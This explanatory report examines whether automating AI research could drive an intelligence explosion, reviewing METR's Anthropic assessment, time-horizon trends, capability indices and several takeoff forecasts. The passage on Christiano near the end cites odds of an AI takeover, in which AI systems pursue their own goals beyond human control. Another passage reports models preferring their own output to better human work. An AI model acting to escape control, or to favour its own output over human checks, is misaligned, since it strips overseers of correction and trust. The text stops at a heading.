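The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the speed of AI's effects depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. That could be true even if AI's capabilities jumped. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, though they don't assume that it would lead to superintelligence. Separately, they claim that AI is pulling further ahead on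 tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones.

There is good evidence that AI's effects lag behind its abilities. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Self-driving cars are an earlier example. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the cars' development followed a path similar to AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours, because safety and practical constraints limited how quickly each version could learn from the road.

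AI companies can use AI in their own research before the rest of the economy adopts it, so AI progress could speed up several-fold while most offices, hospitals and schools work much as before. Slow adoption would hold back AI research mainly by reducing AI companies' revenue, which would leave them less to spend on chips. Even this effect is weak at present, because investors provide most of the money that AI developers spend.

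Governments and the public could also slow AI down on purpose. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Genewein and colleagues expect accidents or near misses to strengthen such opposition, and competition between companies and countries to weaken it. Of the factors in this section, only deliberate action could stop an acceleration even if every technical condition for it were met, and it would have to come in time.

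### Does the record so far count against an explosion?

Some sceptics argue mainly that no acceleration has occurred, rather than that a particular obstacle would stop it. El Louadi (November 2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that sixty years after Good's paper there were "exactly zero instances" of the process Good described. According to the paper, attempts at self-improvement had brought modest gains for one or two rounds before levelling off, and human researchers, not AI models, had come up with every major new design since 2023.

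El Louadi supports this with two graphs, but neither is strong evidence. The first shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sign of acceleration. El Louadi calculated that line from the growth of training compute and a fixed rule for how much compute improves a model, not from test results, so it would look smooth even if AI had begun to discover much better algorithms. The second graph shows that yearly gains on a test called MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. MMLU has a maximum score of 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached it.

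El Louadi also argues that progress should get cheaper if AI is improving itself, whereas companies have been spending more. But Cunningham and colleagues expect a self-sustaining acceleration to make investment in chips and data more profitable, in which case companies would spend more during an explosion too.

The claim that no acceleration had appeared is out of date. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models had made about two years' worth of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the most useful evidence. El Louadi's observation that AI had never improved itself over many generations without human direction still holds, but it can't show how close AI is to doing so.

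### Ramez Naam's case against an explosion

Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but he argued in September 2026 that the feedback loop is too weak. Based on the best current data, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. He therefore doubts that even full automation of AI research would lead to superintelligence within a year or less.

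He gives several reasons why AI's impressive results don't lead to equally fast progress. Real AI research is harder than the tests that models do well on, and extra AI work brings sharply diminishing returns. New ideas also become harder to find, so companies may need better AI just to maintain the current pace.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, published in March 2026, reaches a similar conclusion. It predicts that AI will become central to AI development, but that waste and repetition will increase as companies add more agents and compute. It also predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

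Genewein and colleagues accept that research gets harder but doubt that this would outweigh automation. Maintaining the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s. Finding and training that many people took decades, whereas effective compute has grown roughly tenfold a year, so a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. If research went ten times as fast, the same 18-fold increase would be needed in about five years, but that is only about 1.8-fold a year, well below the growth in effective compute. This comparison assumes that AI research gets harder no faster than chip research did, and it leaves out the experiments that the researchers would need.

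Naam measures the strength of the loop with a model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own calculation gives a much smaller gap than Naam's. On their figures, research effort doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and would have to double every 4.5 points, so the loop would need to be only about 1.8 times as strong as it is now.

Much of the difference could come from how much AI has sped up research. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues uses the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which is probably too high. If the gain were 1.4 to 2 times, the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times as strong, which overlaps with Naam's range. These gains are also self-reported, and the survey wasn't limited to people doing AI research. But they make Naam's estimate plausible on the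 same model, without any new assumption about how quickly research gets harder.

A weak loop makes an explosion less likely, but it doesn't rule out a jump. Naam's threshold is for acceleration that continues without more people or compute, and companies are adding both. A large one-off gain from automating the last parts of research could also raise the pace several-fold before diminishing returns set in. The loop is probably getting stronger, as Cunningham and colleagues concluded. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that better data is needed.

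## Do measurements up to late 2026 show an acceleration beginning?

Measurements from 2026 show AI progress speeding up. At Anthropic, where the evidence is most detailed, the pace has probably about doubled in a year. That is less than the several-fold rise that would count as a jump. The faster period is also too short to show whether the pace will keep rising, hold steady or fall.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

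In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to internal data so that METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the project, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Their data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released, though Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that they did not have unrestricted access to those models. Donations fund METR, which takes no pay from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

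METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other companies do.

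METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the extra progress, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts to 2027 after the assessment came out, and in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) they estimate this multiplier at 1.7.

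Readers can check how fast the scores are rising much better than they can check why. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. The redactions include METR's grounds for giving AI most of the credit. The redacted evidence isn't conclusive either, since METR writes that much of it has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers are unsure how to put it together.

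Anthropic's published account had sounded more definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement was therefore defensible as a central estimate, but it hid how close that estimate was to a doubling.

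### How much faster would researchers have to work?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than twofold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates the size of the effect in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

As in Redwood Research's estimate, faster researchers speed up only the part of progress that comes from better algorithms. To double the overall rate of progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast if they supplied half of the earlier progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.

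Cotra also assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so algorithms improve with the square root of labour and the speed-up needs four to nine times as much labour. A company that has moved faster for several months has also used up more of the easy ideas, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times, as if every researcher worked ten times as fast. Redwood Research's formula, which doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, gives a little over five times.

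Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from the company's internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the estimate. But such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

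If AI did cause most of the doubling, the strongest version of the argument about scarce compute is wrong. With an elasticity of 0.5 between labour and compute, even unlimited labour could at most double research effort, too little to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. Davidson likewise thinks the result rules out the strong bottlenecks some economists have proposed, but not bottlenecks that appear somewhat later. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration in the coming year. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

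### Time horizons

METR also calculates time horizons for public models from many companies. A time horizon is the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in the 20 November 2026 update of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Whether this is an acceleration, and how large, depends on which earlier trend it is compared with.

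| Trend | Doubling time | Doublings a year | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by METR in 2025 | 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3-fold |
| Models since 2023, as Tadepalli used it | 131 days | 2.8 | 6.9-fold |
| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 3.3 | 10-fold |

The pace has nearly doubled compared with the seven-month trend, much as it has at Anthropic, but it has risen by only about a fifth compared with the 131-day trend. A fixed doubling time, however short, is ordinary exponential growth, so the newest figure is not by itself a sign of super-exponential growth.

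The best public models now reach 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. Taken at face value, that is one doubling every 4.2 months over twenty months. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks, but it gives some idea of how much the doubling time can shift with the choice of data.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This correction strengthens the case for an acceleration because the growth before March 2025 now looks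 overstated. By that month the leading horizon was already about an hour, so the models had passed the easy stretch.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including tasks that some or all of them failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves are much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With such an error, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The trend could still be biased if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, because those tasks would then seem shorter than they are. Only METR has the data to check this.

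The main limitation is that most of the tasks with long horizons have answers that a computer can check, which is where AI improves fastest. Models are also improving at the tasks in METR's update that depend on judgement, but from a low level. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

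### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Linear growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to exponential growth in measures such as the time horizon. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174. That was five points above the previous record, a gain that would take about four months at the earlier rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it a week later. Both scores are above the earlier trend, but two models are too few to establish a new one.

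The index had sped up once before. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI progress and tested how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of the measures (the index, the time horizon and a set of mathematics tests) gave strong evidence of an acceleration. The apparent cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

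This earlier acceleration suggests a rival explanation for METR's finding at Anthropic, which is that the company may have started large-scale training in reasoning later than OpenAI did. After METR published its assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist broke the index down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). The acceleration in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI, whose models began to improve about twice as fast and soon set most of the records. Anthropic's models kept to their old pace until late 2025, when they too began to improve about twice as fast. If AI's help with research were compounding, one might expect the leading pace to have doubled twice, to four times the original. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once, at different times.

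This explanation fits the public data well. It would also account for METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together, because the comparison period since March 2024 already includes OpenAI's faster progress. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI contributed at first. The disagreement is about why progress has stayed fast through 2026, and METR's evidence on that point is redacted. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment favours an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic blacked out that explanation.

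### How much of the research does AI do?

Figures from inside the companies measure AI's role in research directly. At Anthropic, the share of research work that AI does with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This is the fastest change in any of the measurements, but it reflects delegation more than the speed of research. Staff may have handed over work that AI could already do months earlier. Two data points also can't show whether the rise is accelerating.

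If AI did that 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest without help, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. To make researchers ten times as productive, as in Cotra's estimate, AI would also have to help them do the other 74% more than seven times as fast. For the lower estimate of five times, it would have to be nearly four times as fast. This is possible, because the 26% leaves out everything that people and AI do together. But either AI speeds up that shared work a great deal, or it has contributed less to the doubling than METR thinks.

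OpenAI published comparable data on 18 November 2026 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, about four times as much as in late August.

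These results are much less impressive than METR's time horizons. The best public models complete half of METR's tasks that are 27 hours long, while OpenAI's agents complete slightly less than half of real tasks that are about three hours long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at a stricter success rate of 80%. The horizons it derives from models' scores on the Epoch index are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in similar data from Google. Real work is messier than a test because it depends on unwritten knowledge of a company's code and goals, and because nobody has prepared it so that a computer can mark the result.

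A constant gap would matter little to whether progress is accelerating, since AI could be 33 times worse at real work than at tests and still improve just as fast. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. This is evidence against reading METR's trend as the pace of research automation, though researchers probably give AI harder tasks of the same length as it improves, which would hold down the measured success rate.

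### Can AI decide what to research?

Better judgement about experiments would be especially important for an acceleration, because it would let a company learn more from the chips it already has. Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) tested this judgement in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. The AI designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them so that better programming could not affect the score. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute.

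That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate it would grow 16-fold in a year, far faster than chip sales. By Whitfill and Wu's argument, AI would need continuing improvement like this to escape the shortage of compute, and this is the clearest sign of it so far. But the trend is less than a year old and comes from only eight tasks, each of which gives the AI results it can use to correct its course.

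AI does far worse when it has to judge an idea without trying it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. A model guessing at random on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Scores on this test show no sign of improvement, so they give no evidence of an acceleration.

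Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tests the same weakness more broadly. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None met that standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious handicap for any system meant to check AI research.

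In Epoch's tests of real work, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index. Since the index misses this 17-point difference, it may also miss changes in how fast real work is improving. However, Epoch tested the models at only one point in time, so the results show that AI still falls short of a good researcher but not how quickly the gap is closing.

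Outside AI research, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). This is a good reason not to treat lines of code or spending on AI as a measure of progress. It doesn't contradict METR's assessment, because in Cotra's calculation a tenfold rise in labour also only doubles AI progress, and METR measured the finished models.

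### A step, a steeper line or a curve?

An acceleration at Anthropic could take any of three forms. A one-off step would raise the models' scores, which would then climb at the old pace. A faster steady exponential would appear on the index as a steeper straight line, and super-exponential growth as a line that keeps bending upwards.

The table shows how hard it is to tell these apart. The assumed old pace is 15 points a year, and the assumed total gain from October 2025 to October 2026 is 29 points. Both roughly match the slopes on METR's graph. The step comes with a single much better model in the second half of that period. In the last row, the pace doubles every year.

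| Points gained | Oct 2025 to Apr 2026 | Apr to Oct 2026 | Oct 2026 to Apr 2027 | Apr to Oct 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, then the old pace | 7.5 | 21.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Steeper straight line | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Upward curve | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |

All three rows reach the same total by October 2026. The steeper line and the upward curve differ by less than three points in each of the first two half-years, which is far too little to detect when the confidence interval for the slope runs from about 23 to 43 points a year. They separate clearly only around April 2027, and if the curve is right, the pace by then is already almost four times the old pace.

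The data are evidence against a one-time jump with no faster growth afterward. Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, was much better than the models before it, and Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could attribute the whole acceleration to that release. But later internal models kept improving at the faster pace, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Part of the rise could still be a one-time jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits well.

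Choosing between the steeper line and the curve is harder. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old pace, which would form a rough curve made of ever steeper lines. dprkay also gives reasons for doubt. The error bars are wide, so the pattern may be noise that happens to match what people expected. The number of researchers has been growing, and two of the eleven quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring. Test designers also respond to new models by writing harder tests, which may push any index built from tests towards straight lines even if the underlying progress is curving upwards.

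Whether the acceleration continues depends on its cause. A company can switch to large-scale reasoning training only once, so a speed-up from that switch should make the trend steeper and then leave it at the new slope. If AI's help with research is responsible, progress should keep accelerating as models improve. Davidson points out that the speed-up makes an explosion more likely even if AI contributed little to it. If research effort didn't grow much, a given amount of effort must have produced more progress than expected, and higher returns to effort make an explosion more likely once AI does the research.

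The mathematics shows why past data cannot reveal whether growth is heading for a vertical asymptote. Ord writes the speed of improvement as a function f(A) of the current capability, A. The time needed to climb from today's level, A₀, to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

There is an asymptote only if this integral is finite. The progress researchers have already measured took a finite number of months, whatever the shape of its curve, so whether the integral is finite depends entirely on progress they have not yet measured.

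The percentage growth rate doubles as capability (A) rises from 10 to 100 under two of the functions that fit Ord's scheme, f(A) = A·log(A) and f(A) = A^1.3, each multiplied by a constant. Halfway up, on a logarithmic scale, the rate has risen by 50% under the first and 41% under the second, a difference that no current index could pick up. Yet capability becomes infinite on a definite date under the second function and never does under the first. A third function could closely match both up to 100 and then level off.

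Recent measurements are more informative about a jump in 2027 than about where the growth would end, because a jump depends only on how the next few generations of models compare with the last few. To use the measurements to detect a jump, outsiders would need the scores of internal models every few months, and so far METR has published such a series only once, for one company.

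## How long would the jump take, and how stable are the forecasts?

Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion mostly think its steep part would last between a few months and about two years. They measure it from different start and end points, so some of their disagreements are only about definitions. Their forecasts of when it would begin are less stable. Between the start of 2026 and August, the group that publishes the most detailed forecasts moved one of its main milestones about two years earlier.

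### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which an intelligence explosion produces superintelligence by the end of 2027. In a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long the explosion would take. They measured from the arrival of a "superhuman coder", and assumed that this would happen in March 2027 and that training compute would not grow afterward.

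| Milestone | Median date | 80% range | Software progress (people alone = 1) | Time people alone would need for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the coding of the best human engineer, but faster and in many copies | March 2027 (assumed) | | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the whole job of the best human researcher, but faster and in many copies | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | 25 | 19 years |
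| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better at AI research than the best human | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence: much better than the best human at every cognitive task | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | 2,000 | |

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need without AI's help and how much AI would speed up the work. Without that help, people would probably need about four years to get from the coder to the researcher. If AI's speed-up grows at a constant percentage rate from 5 times to 25 times during that step, it averages about 12 times, and the step takes about four months.

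The forecasters expected the superhuman coder to make coding about 100 times as fast but research only 5 times as fast, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results.

If each of the three steps took its median time, the whole sequence would take less than eight months. The median for the whole sequence is longer, at 13 months, because a step can exceed its median by much more than it can fall short of it. The last step is the most uncertain, with an 80% range of 2.4 to a million years of human research. Superintelligence could therefore follow the coder within three months, or not arrive this century.

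At the median dates, software progress becomes 50 times as fast in eight months, a much larger speedup than a jump requires. The average of four forecasts from the company FutureSearch had a slower start, with the first step taking 0.55 years, compared with 0.3 years in Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

In August 2025 Davidson and Houlden published a simulation for Forethought that starts when a company fully automates its AI research. They assumed that the company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They then asked how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would fit into one year. They held compute fixed and ran the simulation many times with different values for three main parameters:

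- **Initial speed-up.** Full automation makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.
- **Returns to research effort (r).** The value starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **Room for improvement.** Software can become more efficient by a factor of ten between 6 and 16 times over before it reaches its limits.

| Chance of fitting in | Within one year | Within four months |
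|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years of progress | 20% | 10% |

With middle values for the parameters, most of the gain comes from the initial speed-up. If software improves eight times as fast for a year, that year produces eight years' worth of software progress at the earlier pace. That counts as four years of AI progress, because Davidson and Houlden assume that half of AI progress has come from software and half from compute.

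Progress speeds up only a little more in this middle case. The simulation lowers r steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. If r starts at 1.2 and software has room for ten tenfold improvements, r falls below 1 after about six doublings. By then progress is at most about 1.5 times as fast as it was just after automation.

Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so fitting ten years of progress into one would require ten tenfold improvements from software alone before it reached its limits. Forethought concludes that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as before and might be more than 10 times as fast, but not 30 times without a fundamentally new way of building AI.

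The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. When asked directly, five researchers estimated that such automation would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the average rose to 14. Davidson and Houlden are even less sure how much room software has to improve. They warn of "garbage in, garbage out" and describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

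They compare the explosion with progress from 2020 to 2024, but the pace at Anthropic has probably about doubled since. Making three years of progress at the old rate in one year would then be only 1.5 times as fast as Anthropic's current pace, which wouldn't count as a jump.

### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculate that about 17 months after full automation, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. They use the standard research equation with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research. The growth rate of software quality, A, is then proportional to A^(1.40 − 1.01), or A^0.39. Each doubling of A makes progress about 31% faster, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, as they estimate it does today, nine doublings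 take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Most of the acceleration comes late. Progress becomes about 2.7 times as fast over the first twelve of the 17 months and about seven times as fast over the last twelve.

The calculation is better read as an illustration than a prediction, because it leaves out large effects in both directions. It includes no initial speed-up, so research is no faster on the first day of full automation than it is now. If full automation immediately made software progress eight times as fast, which is the median in Forethought's simulation, progress would reach ten times today's pace about two weeks later.

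Other assumptions make the estimated time too short. With λ = 1.40, twice as many researchers would make research 2.6 times as fast, although λ should be at most 1. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, reaching the tenfold pace takes 23 months instead of 17, and if λ is 0.5 it takes 44 months. The calculation also ignores shortages of compute and data. In two of the three fields, the 90% range for r extends below 1, where progress wouldn't accelerate.

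The five-week figure applies only to software progress. If software supplies half of AI progress and compute keeps growing at its present rate, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast, and a year's worth would take nine to ten weeks.

### Christiano's view in late 2026

In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026) on 16 November 2026, Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year of the interview if AI development does not slow down. He meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything, and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. He also called it urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is "three months or six months or 12 months" away, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

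Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He cited METR's recent finding about Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had recently produced in about a month. In a lecture reported by Scott (2026) in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, he argued that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than the field had advanced in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if AI research sped up similarly. He acknowledged that AI research is messier than mathematics and depends more on compute. Many of its results are also harder to check, so mathematics is only a partial guide.

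Christiano's estimate is a judgement, with no published model behind it. For superintelligence to arrive by November 2027, the remaining automation of AI research and the whole takeoff would have to happen within about a year. His estimate therefore implies about a one-in-three chance of a very short takeoff that starts from partial automation.

He has also given odds for a different event, an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called this "something like a coin flip" within three years if development continues as fast as possible. He told Patel that the risk for the next year alone is closer to 10% than to 1%. These figures are not forecasts of how long a jump would take, because an AI system could be superintelligent without taking over.

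### What other researchers expect

Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence is too weak to make an explosion likely. In a discussion with Kokotajlo published on 27 November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10% to 20% chance that software alone would drive an explosion in the next three years, strong enough to bring about ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated during 2027.

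Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) sampled opinion more broadly in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewing 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI tools first speed up programming, then handle parts of the research, and finally run whole research cycles. They disagreed about what would happen next. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 had technical doubts about explosive growth.

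Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers attributed the difference to having seen earlier objections fail from inside the companies. Sceptics pointed out that companies have reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between carrying out experiments and coming up with good ideas, and often expected the latter to be harder to automate.

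Field and colleagues interviewed a non-random sample of 25 people. They invited 182, and found ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews took place before the acceleration of 2026. They show which questions divide researchers but can't establish how common each view is, and they give no estimate of how long a jump would last.

### Which disagreements are about definitions?

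| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Human research time divided by AI's speed-up | Median 13 months, 80% range from 3 months to more than 70 years |
| Forethought, August 2025 | Full automation of AI research | One year later | Simulation with a range for each parameter | 60% chance of at least 3 years' progress, 20% of at least 10 |
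| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Software progress ten times as fast as today | Research equation with past returns to effort | 17 months |
| Christiano, November 2026 | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Judgement | About a one-in-three chance within a year |
| Erdil, November 2026 | November 2026 | About ten years' progress in six months | Judgement | 10% to 20% chance within three years |

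Different starting points explain some of the differences. Forethought's simulation begins with software progress 8 times as fast as before, while AI 2027's superhuman researcher makes it 25 times as fast. But the AI in Forethought's simulation is only as capable as the researchers it replaces, most of whom are not the best in the world. Forethought considers it closer to AI 2027's superhuman coder, which makes progress 5 times as fast. The two forecasts therefore roughly agree about the first stage.

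AI 2027 and Forethought's simulation disagree about what follows. In AI 2027, software progress eventually becomes 2,000 times as fast as people could make it. Forethought's simulation reaches the limits of software long before that, and gives only about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median.

Erdil's figure is lower than Kokotajlo's but, taken literally, higher than Forethought's, even though Erdil is a sceptic and Forethought takes an explosion seriously. Forethought's simulation gives a 10% to 20% chance of ten years of progress in six months, but only once AI research is fully automated. If full automation has an even chance of happening within three years, the overall chance of such a jump is 5% to 10%. Erdil was giving rough numbers in conversation, so the comparison shouldn't carry much weight.

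The word "automation" causes a similar problem. Field and colleagues told participants that AI systems for automating research are those "able to meaningfully contribute" to developing leading AI models. Today's systems already do that. In Forethought's simulation, the term means AI that can replace every researcher at a company. Two people could therefore agree on what AI can do but disagree about whether automation has happened.

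People who talk about timelines also have different end points in mind. Mowshowitz lists six, including a system with particular abilities, effects in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The abilities could arrive years before the physical effects if factories and laboratories are slow to use what AI discovers.

Better definitions would not resolve two large disagreements: whether AI will fully automate its own research within a few years or only around 2040, and how much software can improve on a fixed stock of chips.

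### How one group's forecasts moved

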